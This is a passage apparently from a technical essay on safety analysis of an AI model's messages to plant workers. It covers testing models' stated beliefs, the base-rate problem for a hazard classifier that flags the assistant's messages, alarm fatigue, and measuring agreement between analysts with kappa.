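The problem largely disappears when the intended reader is a language model, because the analyst can test the actual recipient. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions and counted how often they reversed their answers during persuasive conversations. An analyst can also start two copies of a model from the same state, send the message to only one, and compare them, which nobody can do with a fitter. The analyst should ask for probabilities as well, because yes-or-no answers would miss a shift from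 "probably isolated" to "certainly isolated". The analyst should also record what each copy does, since a model's behavior may not match its stated beliefs.

### When hazardous messages are rare

Suppose the plant nevertheless builds a good automatic classifier. It raises an alarm for 95% of the messages that are hazardous for their reader (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 98% of the harmless ones (its specificity). If one message in 1,000 is hazardous, the results for 100,000 messages would be:

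| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous for its reader | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless for its reader | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are correct, or about 4.5%. In symbols,

P(hazardous | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) ≈ 0.045

Most of the classifier's alarms at the plant are false because harmless messages are so common that the 2% it wrongly flags far outnumber the 95% of hazardous messages it catches. If its developers had tested it on equal numbers of hazardous and harmless messages, about 98% of its alarms would have been correct, and they might have expected the same at the plant. To make even half of the alarms at the plant correct, they would have to raise the specificity from 98% to about 99.9%.

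How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. There are about 21 false alarms for every correct one. If an alarm only adds "Nobody has confirmed this, so try the breaker" to the message, a false one wastes a few seconds. If it holds the message until a supervisor has read it, and the assistant sends 500 messages a day, he would have about ten to read each day, including a hazardous one about every two days. He could manage that, but after a week of mostly false alarms he may stop reading closely.

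A second classifier could check the alarms from the first. If it were equally accurate and made its errors independently, about 69% of the messages that both flagged would be hazardous, and together they would catch 90 of the 100 hazardous ones. However, the models in Chen and colleagues' study agreed closely with one another, so two similar models would probably raise many of the same false alarms.

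The plant would also struggle to confirm the 95% figure. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten hazardous ones, too few to tell a sensitivity of 95% from one of 80%. Checking the messages that raised no alarm is even less efficient. Only about one in 20,000 of them is hazardous, so an analyst who examined 1,000 would have roughly a 5% chance of finding one. The analyst can write hazardous test messages instead, but these may be easier to spot than the ones the assistant produces by accident.

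### Whether two analysts would agree

All these methods depend on judgement about which variables to track, how to word the questions and which readers to test. Carlucci and colleagues think that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce different control structures and sets of hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative safety methods, which are meant to let other people inspect the judgements rather than to remove them. That defence is reasonable, but nobody seems to have measured how large the differences are for message classes.

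A study of how well analysts agree on a message's class would need two stages. In the first, several analysts would separately classify the same messages, using the same variables, description of the reader and facts about the plant. Poor agreement would suggest that the class definitions are too vague. In the second, each analyst would start with only a description of the plant and would also choose the variables. If agreement were good in the first stage but poor in the second, the analysts would mainly be disagreeing about which variables to track.

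The researchers should not report only the percentage of messages on which analysts agree. Suppose two analysts each mark 20 of 1,000 messages as unsafe, and ten of these are the same. They agree on 98% of the messages, but chance alone would give about 96%, so kappa is only 0.49. Of the 30 messages that at least one of them marked as unsafe, they agree on ten.

A random sample would contain few unsafe messages, so the researchers would have to add more of them and report agreement for each class separately. They would also need to decide how much each kind of disagreement matters, since confusing "isolated" with "probably isolated" is usually less serious than confusing "isolated" with "live".

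Finally, the study would need answers from real readers, because analysts can agree and all be wrong. Analysts who have spent a month with the plant's records know that the log shows orders, so they might all pass "The log shows that P-101 is isolated" as harmless. A few minutes on the training rig with a contractor on her first day could show that the message misleads someone who doesn't know this.
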